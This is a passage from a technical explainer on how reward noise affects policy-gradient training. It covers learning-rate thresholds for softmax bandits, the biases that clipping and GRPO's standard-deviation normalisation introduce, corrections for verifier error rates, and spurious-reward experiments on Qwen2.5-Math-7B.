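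This can take a very long time. The experiments in *Small steps no more* used four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten runs of a million rounds at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, all the runs quickly approached the best arm. At 100, one run was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The successful runs at high rates ended much closer to the optimum, with an expected loss per round of around e^(−200) at a rate of 1,000, compared with e^(−14) at a rate of 1.

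Plateaus like these can occur even without reward noise. With a learning rate of 1,000, if the policy chose the second arm first, a noise-free reward of 0.05 would put that arm's parameter 50 above the others. Each of the other arms would then have a probability of about 2 × 10^(−22).

A learner can also eventually converge to the best arm and still have high regret. Baudry and colleagues give the example of a learner that picks a random arm with probability 1/(t log t) in round t, and otherwise picks the arm with the best average so far. It converges to the best arm, but its regret can be of order nΔ/log n, which is almost as bad as not learning at all.

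### The threshold for two arms

For two arms with rewards between −1 and 1, Baudry and colleagues found that regret grows at most as log(n)/(2α) plus a constant when the learning rate α is below a threshold close to the gap Δ. Above that threshold, regret can grow as a power of n.

In their example of the second case, one arm pays +1 or −1 with an average of Δ, and the other always pays 0. The first arm is better, and its noise averages to zero. If rewards were exact, choosing the first arm would always raise its probability, but with noise, a series of −1s can push that probability below 1/(2n). The policy then has at least an even chance of never choosing that arm again in the run.

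Ignoring logarithmic factors, this happens in at least a fraction n^(−Δ/α) of runs, and each of these runs has a regret of almost nΔ. The expected regret is therefore at least of order n^(1 − Δ/α), which is √n when α = 2Δ.

Baudry and colleagues tested this with two arms that both pay +1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 runs that did worse than choosing arms at random:

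| Learning rate | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Δ | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2Δ | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 5Δ | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

If the share of failed runs is proportional to n^(−Δ/α), doubling the number of rounds should multiply it by 0.25, 0.5, 0.71 and 0.87 in the four rows. Between 10,000 and 20,000 rounds, the actual factors were 0.3, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.88. Failed runs recover, as the convergence theorem requires, but at high learning rates they recover too slowly to keep regret low.

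A very low learning rate also increases regret, because the logarithmic term is proportional to 1/α. The best rate is slightly below the threshold, but finding it requires knowing the gap. A learner that knows n but not the gap can set α to √(log(n)/n), which limits regret to order √(n log n), close to the worst-case minimum for any learner.

### A short proof for two arms

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) adapts the proof of the upper bound to continuous time. In this model, the algorithm makes a continuous stream of tiny updates, and the only source of randomness is reward noise with variance 1.

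Let p be the probability of the better arm and Z the difference between its parameter and the other arm's, so that p/(1 − p) = e^Z. Z starts at 0 and rises at an average rate of 2αΔp(1 − p). The proof splits the regret per round into two parts:

Δ(1 − p) = Δp(1 − p) + Δ(1 − p)²

The first part, added up over the run, equals the average final value of Z divided by 2α. To limit Z, Lattimore considers e^Z, which rises at an average rate of 2α(Δ + α)p². This is at most 2α(Δ + α), so the average of e^Z after n rounds is at most 1 + 2α(Δ + α)n. The average of Z cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. The first part of the regret is therefore at most

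log(1 + 2α(Δ + α)n) / (2α)

For the second part, consider e^(−Z), which is (1 − p)/p, the odds against the better arm. These odds change at an average rate of

−2α(Δ − α)(1 − p)²

If α is below Δ, the odds fall on average. They start at 1 and cannot go below 0, so the total of (1 − p)² over the run is at most 1/(2α(Δ − α)). The second part of the regret is therefore at most

Δ / (2α(Δ − α))

which does not grow with n.

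The threshold comes from the factor Δ − α. The Δ term comes from the gap and lowers the odds against the better arm, while the −α term comes from the noise and raises them. The noise raises the odds even though it averages to zero, because a bad reading raises them by more than an equally large good reading lowers them. Above the threshold, the odds rise on average and the proof fails.

### How the threshold depends on noise

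Lattimore's formulas are for σ = 1, but rescaling extends them to any noise level. Dividing all rewards by σ and multiplying the learning rate by σ leaves every update unchanged. The noise then has variance 1, the gap is Δ/σ and the learning rate is ασ. The condition that ασ is below Δ/σ becomes

α < Δ/σ²

Doubling the standard deviation of the noise therefore divides the highest safe learning rate by four. This calculation is not in Lattimore's paper, but Jia and Ouyang (2026) prove the same condition directly in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*.

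With α set to half the threshold, the two parts of the bound add up to

(σ²/Δ) × [log(1 + 1.5(Δ/σ)²n) + 2]

Over long runs, this grows as σ² log(n)/Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, it gives:

| σ | Threshold | Learning rate | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 93 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 317 |

These numbers are lower than the 58, 230 and 921 that the Lai-Robbins formula gives for the same cases. They don't contradict the Lai-Robbins bound because, as Lattimore explains, it doesn't apply to a learning rate chosen to suit a known gap. The same learning rate could fail badly if the gap were much smaller.

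The threshold applies to a policy with one parameter per arm. With a single logit, as in the two-action example, the same learning rate changes the probabilities half as fast, so the threshold is 2Δ/σ², which is 0.5 for Δ = 1 and noise of ±2.

The continuous-time formula is also too loose when noise is low. It sets no limit on α when σ = 0, but the four-arm example showed that a high learning rate can cause a long plateau even with exact rewards. In the ordinary algorithm, the size of an update depends on the whole observed reward, including the true part. Baudry and colleagues give a condition of roughly α < Δ/s² for this algorithm, where s² is an upper limit on the average squared reward and on the averages of its higher powers. Reducing the noise therefore allows a higher learning rate only until the true rewards account for most of s².

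### With many arms, noise can pick the winner

With more than two arms, the learning rate may have to be far smaller. Lattimore shows this with a best arm, a second arm that is worse by a small gap Δ, and many bad arms that are worse by 1. Only the first two arms have noisy rewards, which simplifies the proof.

At first, the policy mostly picks bad arms, so both good arms are well above its average. Their parameters rise while those of the bad arms fall. But the expected update to an arm is proportional to its probability, so whichever good arm is ahead rises faster. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the best and second arms, the best arm's lead changes at an average rate of

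α × [p₂Δ + (p₁ − p₂)R]

where R is the policy's current expected regret per round, which starts close to 1. The term p₂Δ always favours the best arm, but it is tiny. The other term favours whichever arm is ahead. If noise puts the second arm ahead early on, its lead tends to grow.

By the time the policy has almost stopped choosing the bad arms, one of the two good arms has nearly all the probability. If it is the second-best arm, the best arm's probability can be below 1/n, and the policy then has at least an even chance of not recovering within the run. Until it recovers, it loses Δ in almost every round.

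Lattimore's informal analysis shows how small α has to be to prevent this. While the lead is small, it roughly follows a normal distribution. After a short time, its mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, and the mean is 2Δ/√α times the standard deviation. This gives the following chances that the wrong arm is ahead when the early lead becomes decisive:

| Learning rate | Mean lead, in standard deviations | Chance that the second arm is ahead |
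|---|---|---|
| Δ² | 2 | 2% |
| 4Δ² | 1 | 16% |
| 100Δ² | 0.2 | 42% |

In the formal theorem, expected regret is at least a constant times nΔ if α is between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by k, and the number of arms is at least a constant times log(n/Δ). The bound applies to a fixed number of rounds, so it does not contradict the convergence theorem. Lattimore notes that policy gradient still finds the best arm eventually.

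He remarks that without noise the best arm would always stay ahead. The arms start level, the term p₂Δ gives the best arm a small lead, and from then on both terms favour it. The noise averages to zero and leaves every expected update unchanged, but in this model only noise can make training end up on the wrong arm.

Even with exact rewards, an algorithm that samples its actions can come to favor a worse arm, because the sampling is random too. Choosing the second arm several times early on can make it more likely to be chosen than the best arm. In some cases this can't happen. Baudry and colleagues prove that if the best arm always gives a reward of 0 and the others always give −Δ, the best arm remains the most likely choice throughout, at any learning rate.

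Lattimore also simulated the ordinary algorithm on this problem, with Δ = 0.002 and 40 runs at each of six learning rates, and found the behaviour the theorem predicts. A second set of simulations with three arms suggested that three are too few to cause it.

The same approximation can be extended to noise of variance σ² and bad arms that are worse by D instead of 1. The mean lead is then 2Δ/(σ√(αD)) standard deviations. To keep it at 2 or more, α must be at most

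Δ²/(Dσ²)

As with two arms, doubling the standard deviation of the noise requires dividing the learning rate by four. Halving the gap now also requires dividing the rate by four, whereas with two arms it requires only halving the rate.

### Learning rates that are low enough

A sufficiently low learning rate does prevent this failure. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves an upper bound for the ordinary algorithm with rewards between 0 and 1. If Δ is the smallest gap, D is the largest, and

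α ≤ Δ² / (120 D log(nk))

then regret is at most of order k log(k) log(n)/α. The proof shows that, with high probability, the best arm's parameter never falls more than 1 below any other arm's. The best arm therefore always keeps a reasonable share of the probability, and the policy can continue to learn about it.

With ten arms, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and 100,000 rounds, the required learning rate is about 0.000006. Even if the constant hidden in the regret bound were 1, the bound would be about 44 million, but no learner's regret could exceed 100,000. The result therefore describes how regret grows over much longer runs and gives no useful limit here.

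Jia and Ouyang prove that regret in the continuous-time model is logarithmic when α is below 2Δ/(kσ²), where σ² is the largest noise variance of any arm. This limit can be well above Δ², but the result is compatible with Lattimore's example because the bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. For ten arms with σ = 1, a smallest gap of 0.002, a largest gap of 1 and a learning rate of half the limit, the constant is above 10^31. Regret could therefore grow in proportion to n for any realistic number of rounds before the logarithmic growth became visible.

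The limit on a constant learning rate must depend on k if regret is to stay logarithmic indefinitely. Baudry and colleagues prove that for any constant learning rate above a certain multiple of 1/(k − 1), there is a problem on which regret grows as a power of n. Lattimore's condition has no such factor, but his learning rate depends on the number of rounds, while theirs stays fixed as the number of rounds grows.

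If all the worse arms have the same gap, Baudry and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for learning rates up to about 2Δ/(k + 2), so the rate does not need to be of order Δ². There is then no close second-best arm that noise could lead the policy to favour.

Lattimore suggests that a learning rate that increases over time might work better. The rate has to be low at the start, when a few noisy rewards can put the wrong arm ahead. Once the best arm has a large lead, a much higher rate would be safe, but the learner cannot observe this lead because it does not know which arm is best. *Small steps no more* also proposes increasing the rate, because low rates did better early in its experiments and high rates did better late. The usual schedule instead lowers the rate during training.

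## Training steps that turn zero-mean noise into bias

Zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged only if the update is linear in the reward, so the algorithm can only multiply the reward by a constant or add a constant to it. REINFORCE, the algorithm in Timor and colleagues' theorem, meets this condition. Many training systems do not, because they cap rewards, divide them by their spread, or convert them to pass or fail before computing the update.

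Suppose an algorithm replaces each observed reward R = r(a) + ξ with h(R). Training then follows the gradient of the average of h(R), which depends on the average of h(r(a) + ξ) for each action a. If h(R) = cR + d, this average is c × r(a) + d, and the expected gradient is c times the true one. If h is curved or has kinks, noise generally shifts the average away from h(r(a)) by a different amount for each action, which biases the gradient even though the noise itself averages to zero.

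### Clipping rewards

Clipping rewards to the range 0 to 1 replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. In the two-action example, clipping would not change the true rewards, which are 1 for A and 0 for B.

Suppose action A has a true reward of 1, action B has a true reward of 0, and training clips rewards to the range [0, 1]. With noise of ±0.5, each sign equally likely, A's readings of 1.5 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. B's readings of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Clipping therefore reduces the difference between the actions from 1 to 0.5, which halves the expected gradient. With noise of ±2, both actions give 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the difference is zero and more rollouts cannot recover it.

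This happens because clipping removes the upward errors on A and the downward errors on B, leaving only errors that narrow the gap between the two actions.

How much clipping shrinks the difference between A's and B's average rewards depends on the shape of the noise as well as its variance. Normally distributed noise leaves a difference of 0.61 when σ is 0.5 and 0.20 when σ is 2. Skewed noise can reverse the gradient. Suppose A's error is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1, while B's is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. After clipping, A averages 0.1 and B averages 0.25, so training favours B.

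Clipping to a wider range avoids the problem. With noise of ±2, all the readings lie between −2 and 3, so clipping to that range changes nothing. Averaging several readings of each output before clipping also helps. The average of 16 such readings has a standard deviation of 0.5, and clipping it to the original range leaves a difference of 0.61, whereas clipping each reading before averaging leaves no difference.

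Converting scores to pass or fail has a similar effect. It turns zero-mean noise into random flips of a 0/1 reward. With a cutoff of 0.5 and normally distributed noise with σ = 0.5, A fails 16% of the time and B passes 16% of the time. At σ = 2, both figures are 40%.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, generates K outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. This saves the cost of training a critic, a second model that predicts rewards to serve as a baseline. GRPO multiplies each output's score by its advantage:

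(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean includes the output's own reward, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by (K − 1)/K. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) also shows this. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because noise increases it.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. It also does not divide each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does. Dividing by length favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones. This bias exists even with exact rewards, and zero-mean noise does not add to it, because the length is a constant once the response is fixed.

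If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, its exact 0/1 rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages of a right and a wrong output differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)) in a large group. This difference is 2 at 50% success and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias".

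Noise with variance σ² changes the difference to

1 / √(p(1 − p) + σ²)

With σ = 2, GRPO's scaling factor is 0.49 for prompts with a 50% success rate and 0.50 for prompts with a 5% success rate. The noise makes the updates smaller and removes nearly all the extra weight on hard prompts, so GRPO behaves much like Dr. GRPO with half the learning rate.

This can change the direction of an update that combines several prompts. Suppose the derivative of the success rate with respect to one parameter is 0.2 on a prompt the model solves 50% of the time and −0.1 on a prompt it solves 5% of the time. With exact rewards, GRPO's combined gradient is 2 × 0.2 − 4.6 × 0.1 = −0.06. With noise of σ = 2, it is about +0.05. Dr. GRPO gives +0.1 in both cases.

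The noise therefore biases GRPO relative to its noise-free update, but moves it towards the gradient of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick explain that with exact rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. With noise, integrating the formula above gives arcsin((2p − 1)/√(1 + 4σ²)), which is nearly linear in p when σ is large.

This is a loss only if the extra weight was useful. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues argue that the variance of a prompt's rewards estimates the local curvature of the objective, so the division gives each prompt a suitable step size. They prove that, under an assumption about how prompts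 interact, REINFORCE converges faster with the division than without it. Large reward noise would undermine this benefit because the observed variance would come mostly from the noise.

The division also gives less weight to prompts with noisier rewards. At 50% success, a prompt with exact rewards would have about four times the influence of one whose reward noise has σ = 2. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch's rewards avoids this, because every prompt then has the same divisor.

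### Small and unanimous groups

The formula above assumes a large group, in which the standard deviation is almost constant. In a small group, a single large error raises both the reward and the standard deviation, and the larger standard deviation reduces the error's effect. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that after rescaling, the resulting bias in GRPO's expected gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

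The bias is easiest to see when K is 2. The higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, so only their order matters. Suppose B's reward is always 0, while A's is −1 with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1, so A's mean reward is 1. When a group contains both actions, A gets the lower reward nine times out of ten. The expected update therefore favours B, even though A has the higher mean reward and the noise has zero mean.

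The update still favours B in groups of 16. If half the outputs choose each action, the average update to the logit is about −0.15, compared with +0.5 for exact rewards. In very large groups, the update favours A again. Dr. GRPO favours A on average at any group size above one.

Another problem arises when all the outputs in a group have the same true reward. With exact rewards, such a group has no effect on the policy. These groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

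Even slight noise breaks these ties. GRPO then divides the differences by their tiny standard deviation, so noise with σ = 0.01 produces advantages as large as those in a group with both right and wrong answers. If the noise is independent of the outputs, these updates average to zero but add variance. In Dr. GRPO, the advantages stay around 0.01. Some systems discard groups whose standard deviation is zero, but this filter misses groups where noise has broken the tie.

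*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for individual prompts. The error of GRPO's gradient estimate has a lower bound that is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

### Why random flips preserve the direction

Random flips of a 0/1 reward do not average to zero, but they preserve the gradient's direction when the retention factor J is positive. To derive this, write FP and FN for the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. The average observed reward is 1 − FN for a right output and FP for a wrong one. A single formula covers both, with r equal to 1 or 0:

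average observed reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × r = FP + J × r

Substituting this into the policy gradient gives

Σ π′(a) × [FP + J × r(a)] = FP × Σ π′(a) + J × Σ π′(a) r(a)

The first sum on the right is zero and the second is the true gradient, so J times the true gradient remains. In training, Rad and colleagues found that the direction changed at J = 0, as predicted.

The derivation requires FP and FN to be the same for all outputs to a prompt. It holds for REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO. For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the factor in large groups is

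J × (standard deviation of true rewards) / (standard deviation of observed rewards)

The table shows the difference in advantage between a right and a wrong output. The flips come from the earlier verifier, which has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, so J is 0.7.

| Success rate | GRPO, exact rewards | GRPO, random flips | GRPO, zero-mean noise with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
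| 5% | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.50 |

In Dr. GRPO, the difference is 0.7 with flips and 1 in the other two cases, whatever the success rate.

### How a KL penalty moves the optimum

If the objective contains only the reward, multiplying all the rewards by 0.7 does not change which policy is best. But developers often subtract a KL term, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the average, under the current policy, of log(current probability / starting probability). Flips shrink the reward but not the penalty, so the policy that maximizes the combined objective is closer to the starting model.

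For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) with exact rewards and by e^(J/β) with flips. Flips therefore change the optimum as much as raising the coefficient from β to β/J would. With a starting success rate of 50%, β = 0.5 and J = 0.7, flips lower the best policy's success rate from 88% to 80%. Reducing β to 0.35 would close this gap, but more training would not.

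In GRPO, the standard deviation also affects the balance between reward and penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues derive a formula for the success rate after each update, assuming that each update fully optimises the penalised objective. They prove that flips lower the rate at which it settles, though it stays above that of the starting model. Applying the same method to zero-mean noise gives the last column of this table, again with a 50% start and β = 0.5:

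| | Exact rewards | Random flips, J = 0.7 | Zero-mean noise, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| GRPO | nearly 100% | 97% | 73% |

Zero-mean noise does not move the optimum of Dr. GRPO. It harms GRPO more than the flips do, because it raises the standard deviation of the rewards to about 2, and GRPO shrinks the reward term when it divides by that standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues leave out the KL penalty. They argue that it is meant to keep the policy near the outputs on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier makes this unnecessary. Leaving it out also prevents this shift in the optimum.

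### Correcting for known flip rates

If the error rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt it from earlier work on classifiers trained with wrong labels:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J

With the rates above, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted output and −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. A right output then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and a wrong one averages 0, so the noise from the flips now has zero mean.

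This restores the expected gradient exactly for Dr. GRPO, but has no effect by itself for GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the variance expected from the flips, and divide by the square root of the result.

This second step is approximate and can be far off in small groups. For one of the reward models in the paper's experiments, with groups of five, the estimated variance is 0.52 if two outputs pass and −0.15 if four do. The true variance of a 0/1 reward is always between 0 and 0.25. The paper replaces negative estimates with a small positive number, which can make the resulting update very large.

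The first experiments applied known flip rates to exact rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for ten epochs with groups of five and β = 0.01. These are the final accuracies for Dr. GRPO:

| Model | FP, FN | J | Exact rewards | Flips, uncorrected | Flips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
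| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The effect of flips also depended on the model. On MATH, a harder set of problems, flips with J = 0.3 reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 52.2% to 24.9%, and the correction raised it to 31.6%. The same flips reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B by only 0.2 percentage points.

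El Mansouri and colleagues then used real reward models, converting their scores to 0 or 1. To estimate the models' error rates, they set aside 20% of the problems and inserted mistakes into half of the correct answers. The correction raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO. Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, rising from 52.5% to 59.2% with a reward model that rejected 39% of right answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

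The theory does not fully explain these gains. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, as in these experiments, the correction for Dr. GRPO only divides every advantage by J. It scales the signal and the noise equally, so it recovers none of the lost samples. The optimiser, AdamW, also largely cancels any constant rescaling of the whole gradient. That mainly leaves a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward, but at β = 0.01 the penalty should hardly affect the optimum. For a prompt that starts at 50% success, the optimal success rate is above 99.99% even when J is 0.1.

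Chance may account for some of the differences. In GRPO, correcting the rewards without replacing the standard deviation should give the same updates as no correction. Yet with one reward model it scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for no correction. El Mansouri and colleagues read this as evidence that both steps are necessary, but a gap of 3.7 points between equivalent methods suggests large variation between runs. The full GRPO correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models, which is smaller than that gap. But the correction improved results in all 22 of the main Dr. GRPO comparisons, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Running Dr. GRPO without the correction but with β multiplied by J would show how much of the improvement comes from the weaker penalty.

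These runs also omitted the usual clipping of probability ratios. In a shorter test with Llama-3.2-1B, standard clipping improved the uncorrected results by about 6 points, and the correction added another 4 to 8.

### Correcting with only the false-negative rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for the same problem. The backward correction adjusts the observed reward to make the gradient unbiased. It needs both error rates and, according to Gupta and Joshi, becomes noisy when J is small. The forward correction reweights the scores so that the expected update has the right direction, and it needs only the false-negative rate.

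Knowing one error rate can be enough because the gradient's direction does not depend on its overall scale. Suppose an accepted output gets a weight of FN, the false negative rate, and a rejected one gets FN − 1. With 20% false negatives, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct output then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With 10% false positives, an incorrect output averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. The expected gradient is therefore J times the true one.

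These weights are the observed reward minus 0.8. In plain REINFORCE, subtracting 0.8 would only act as a baseline, so any larger benefit must come from how the correction interacts with the rest of the training method. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues apply both their corrections after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the outputs that a rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the share of rejections rechecked at about 10%. Suppose the checker accepts 40 of 100 outputs, all correctly, and rejects 60. If one in six of the rechecked rejections turns out to be correct, then the checker has rejected about 10 of the 50 correct outputs, a false-negative rate of 20%.

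Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward correction converged faster and remained stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi reported that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues reported gains of up to 6.7 points, but the two papers used different models and tasks.

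Both papers assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether an output is right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Neither paper tested its method on a false positive that the policy could learn to trigger.

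## Experiments with rewards that are random or have noise added on purpose

In experiments since 2025, some language models became much better at mathematics when trained with rewards decided by coin flips, which should not push a policy gradient in any particular direction. Other researchers added a little noise to accurate rewards and reported faster learning. Both results seem to conflict with the claim that zero-mean noise adds only variance.

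### What a coin-flip reward tests

Suppose each output gets a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contains. The expected reward is then 0.5 for every output, so the true gradient is zero. REINFORCE still updates the parameters after each batch, but the updates average to zero.

If accuracy changes anyway, the cause may be a biased algorithm or accumulated chance. A biased algorithm moves most runs in the same direction, while chance moves them in different directions. Because chance alone can move a single run far from where it started, it takes several runs with different random seeds to tell the two apart.

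Accuracy can also drift slightly when the average θ does not change, because probabilities are a curved function of θ. In the two-action example with p = 0.9, one update with a learning rate of 1 and a random advantage of +1 or −1 leaves the average θ unchanged but lowers the average p to 0.897. Starting from p = 0.1, the same update raises the average p to 0.103. Random updates slightly raise the average probability of actions that the policy rarely takes.

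### Gains on MATH-500

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO. They used 16 outputs per prompt and no KL penalty, and varied only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. These are the gains after 300 steps:

| An output gets a reward of 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
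|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a wrong answer that was the model's most common one | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed answer | 13.8 |

Only the coin-flip reward is pure noise. The other rewards depend on the output, so the model can learn something from them even when they are wrong.

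Accuracy also eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when the probability of a reward of 1 was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5. With a probability of 0.001, only about one group in each batch of 64 contains a reward of 1, and the other groups have no effect on the policy.

Most other models did not benefit from coin-flip rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat or got worse, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more slowly. Gains also depended on the benchmark. Coin flips raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, none of the four substitute rewards added more than 4.5 points.

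Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Coin-flip training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain. The Llama models and the base OLMo 2 model wrote little or no code, so they had no such habit to strengthen.

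### How clipping could favour likely outputs

Something other than the coin-flip reward must have favoured answers with code, because the reward did not depend on the answer. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the clipping of probability ratios, a standard part of GRPO.

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of outputs. In these experiments, each batch had 1,024 outputs and gave eight updates. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the outputs, so GRPO weights each token by its current probability divided by its old one. Clipping limits how far this ratio can push an update. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, it works as follows:

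| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | raises the probability | no effect | upward |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | raises the probability | lowers the probability | none |
| Above 1.2 | no effect | lowers the probability | downward |

Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back towards its old value once it has moved too far. For likely tokens, this pull works in only one direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping can pull it up after a fall but never down after a rise. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping can pull it either way.

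To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, either by removing it from the code or by making only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose and accuracy improved consistently across seeds. Without it, token probabilities stayed about constant and accuracy did not improve on average.

The comparison has weaknesses. The runs with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less chance to change. Results varied widely in the runs with clipping removed from the code, and some seeds reached high accuracy.

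In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the other outputs' average reward as a baseline, and with REBEL, which approximates a related gradient. Accuracy changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, which both clip. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, which could be chance. Their bandit problem with two equally good arms gives stronger evidence of bias, because GRPO favoured whichever arm was more likely at the start and REINFORCE did not.

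### Memorised problems and low starting scores

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problems.

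Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. They conclude that random rewards help the model recall memorised answers. They attribute this partly to clipping, which favours tokens the model already finds likely, such as those in memorised answers.

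However, the arithmetic test does not fully isolate the effect of memorisation, because it also requires a different skill from MATH-500. A model might not already have a better method for long calculations, in which case random rewards would fail even if memorised answers had played no part in the earlier gains.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with those from official releases and standardised evaluations, and found discrepancies. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short summary of the original paper, corrects for this by subtracting about 15 points from the gains, which leaves about 5 points for coin-flip rewards and 15 for correct ones.

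Results from Shao and colleagues support this concern. Changing the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 63.2%. A prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised it to 68.8%, nearly as much as coin-flip training. Wu and colleagues also found that the model did much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to the level it already reached without the template.

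### Entropy with and without clipping

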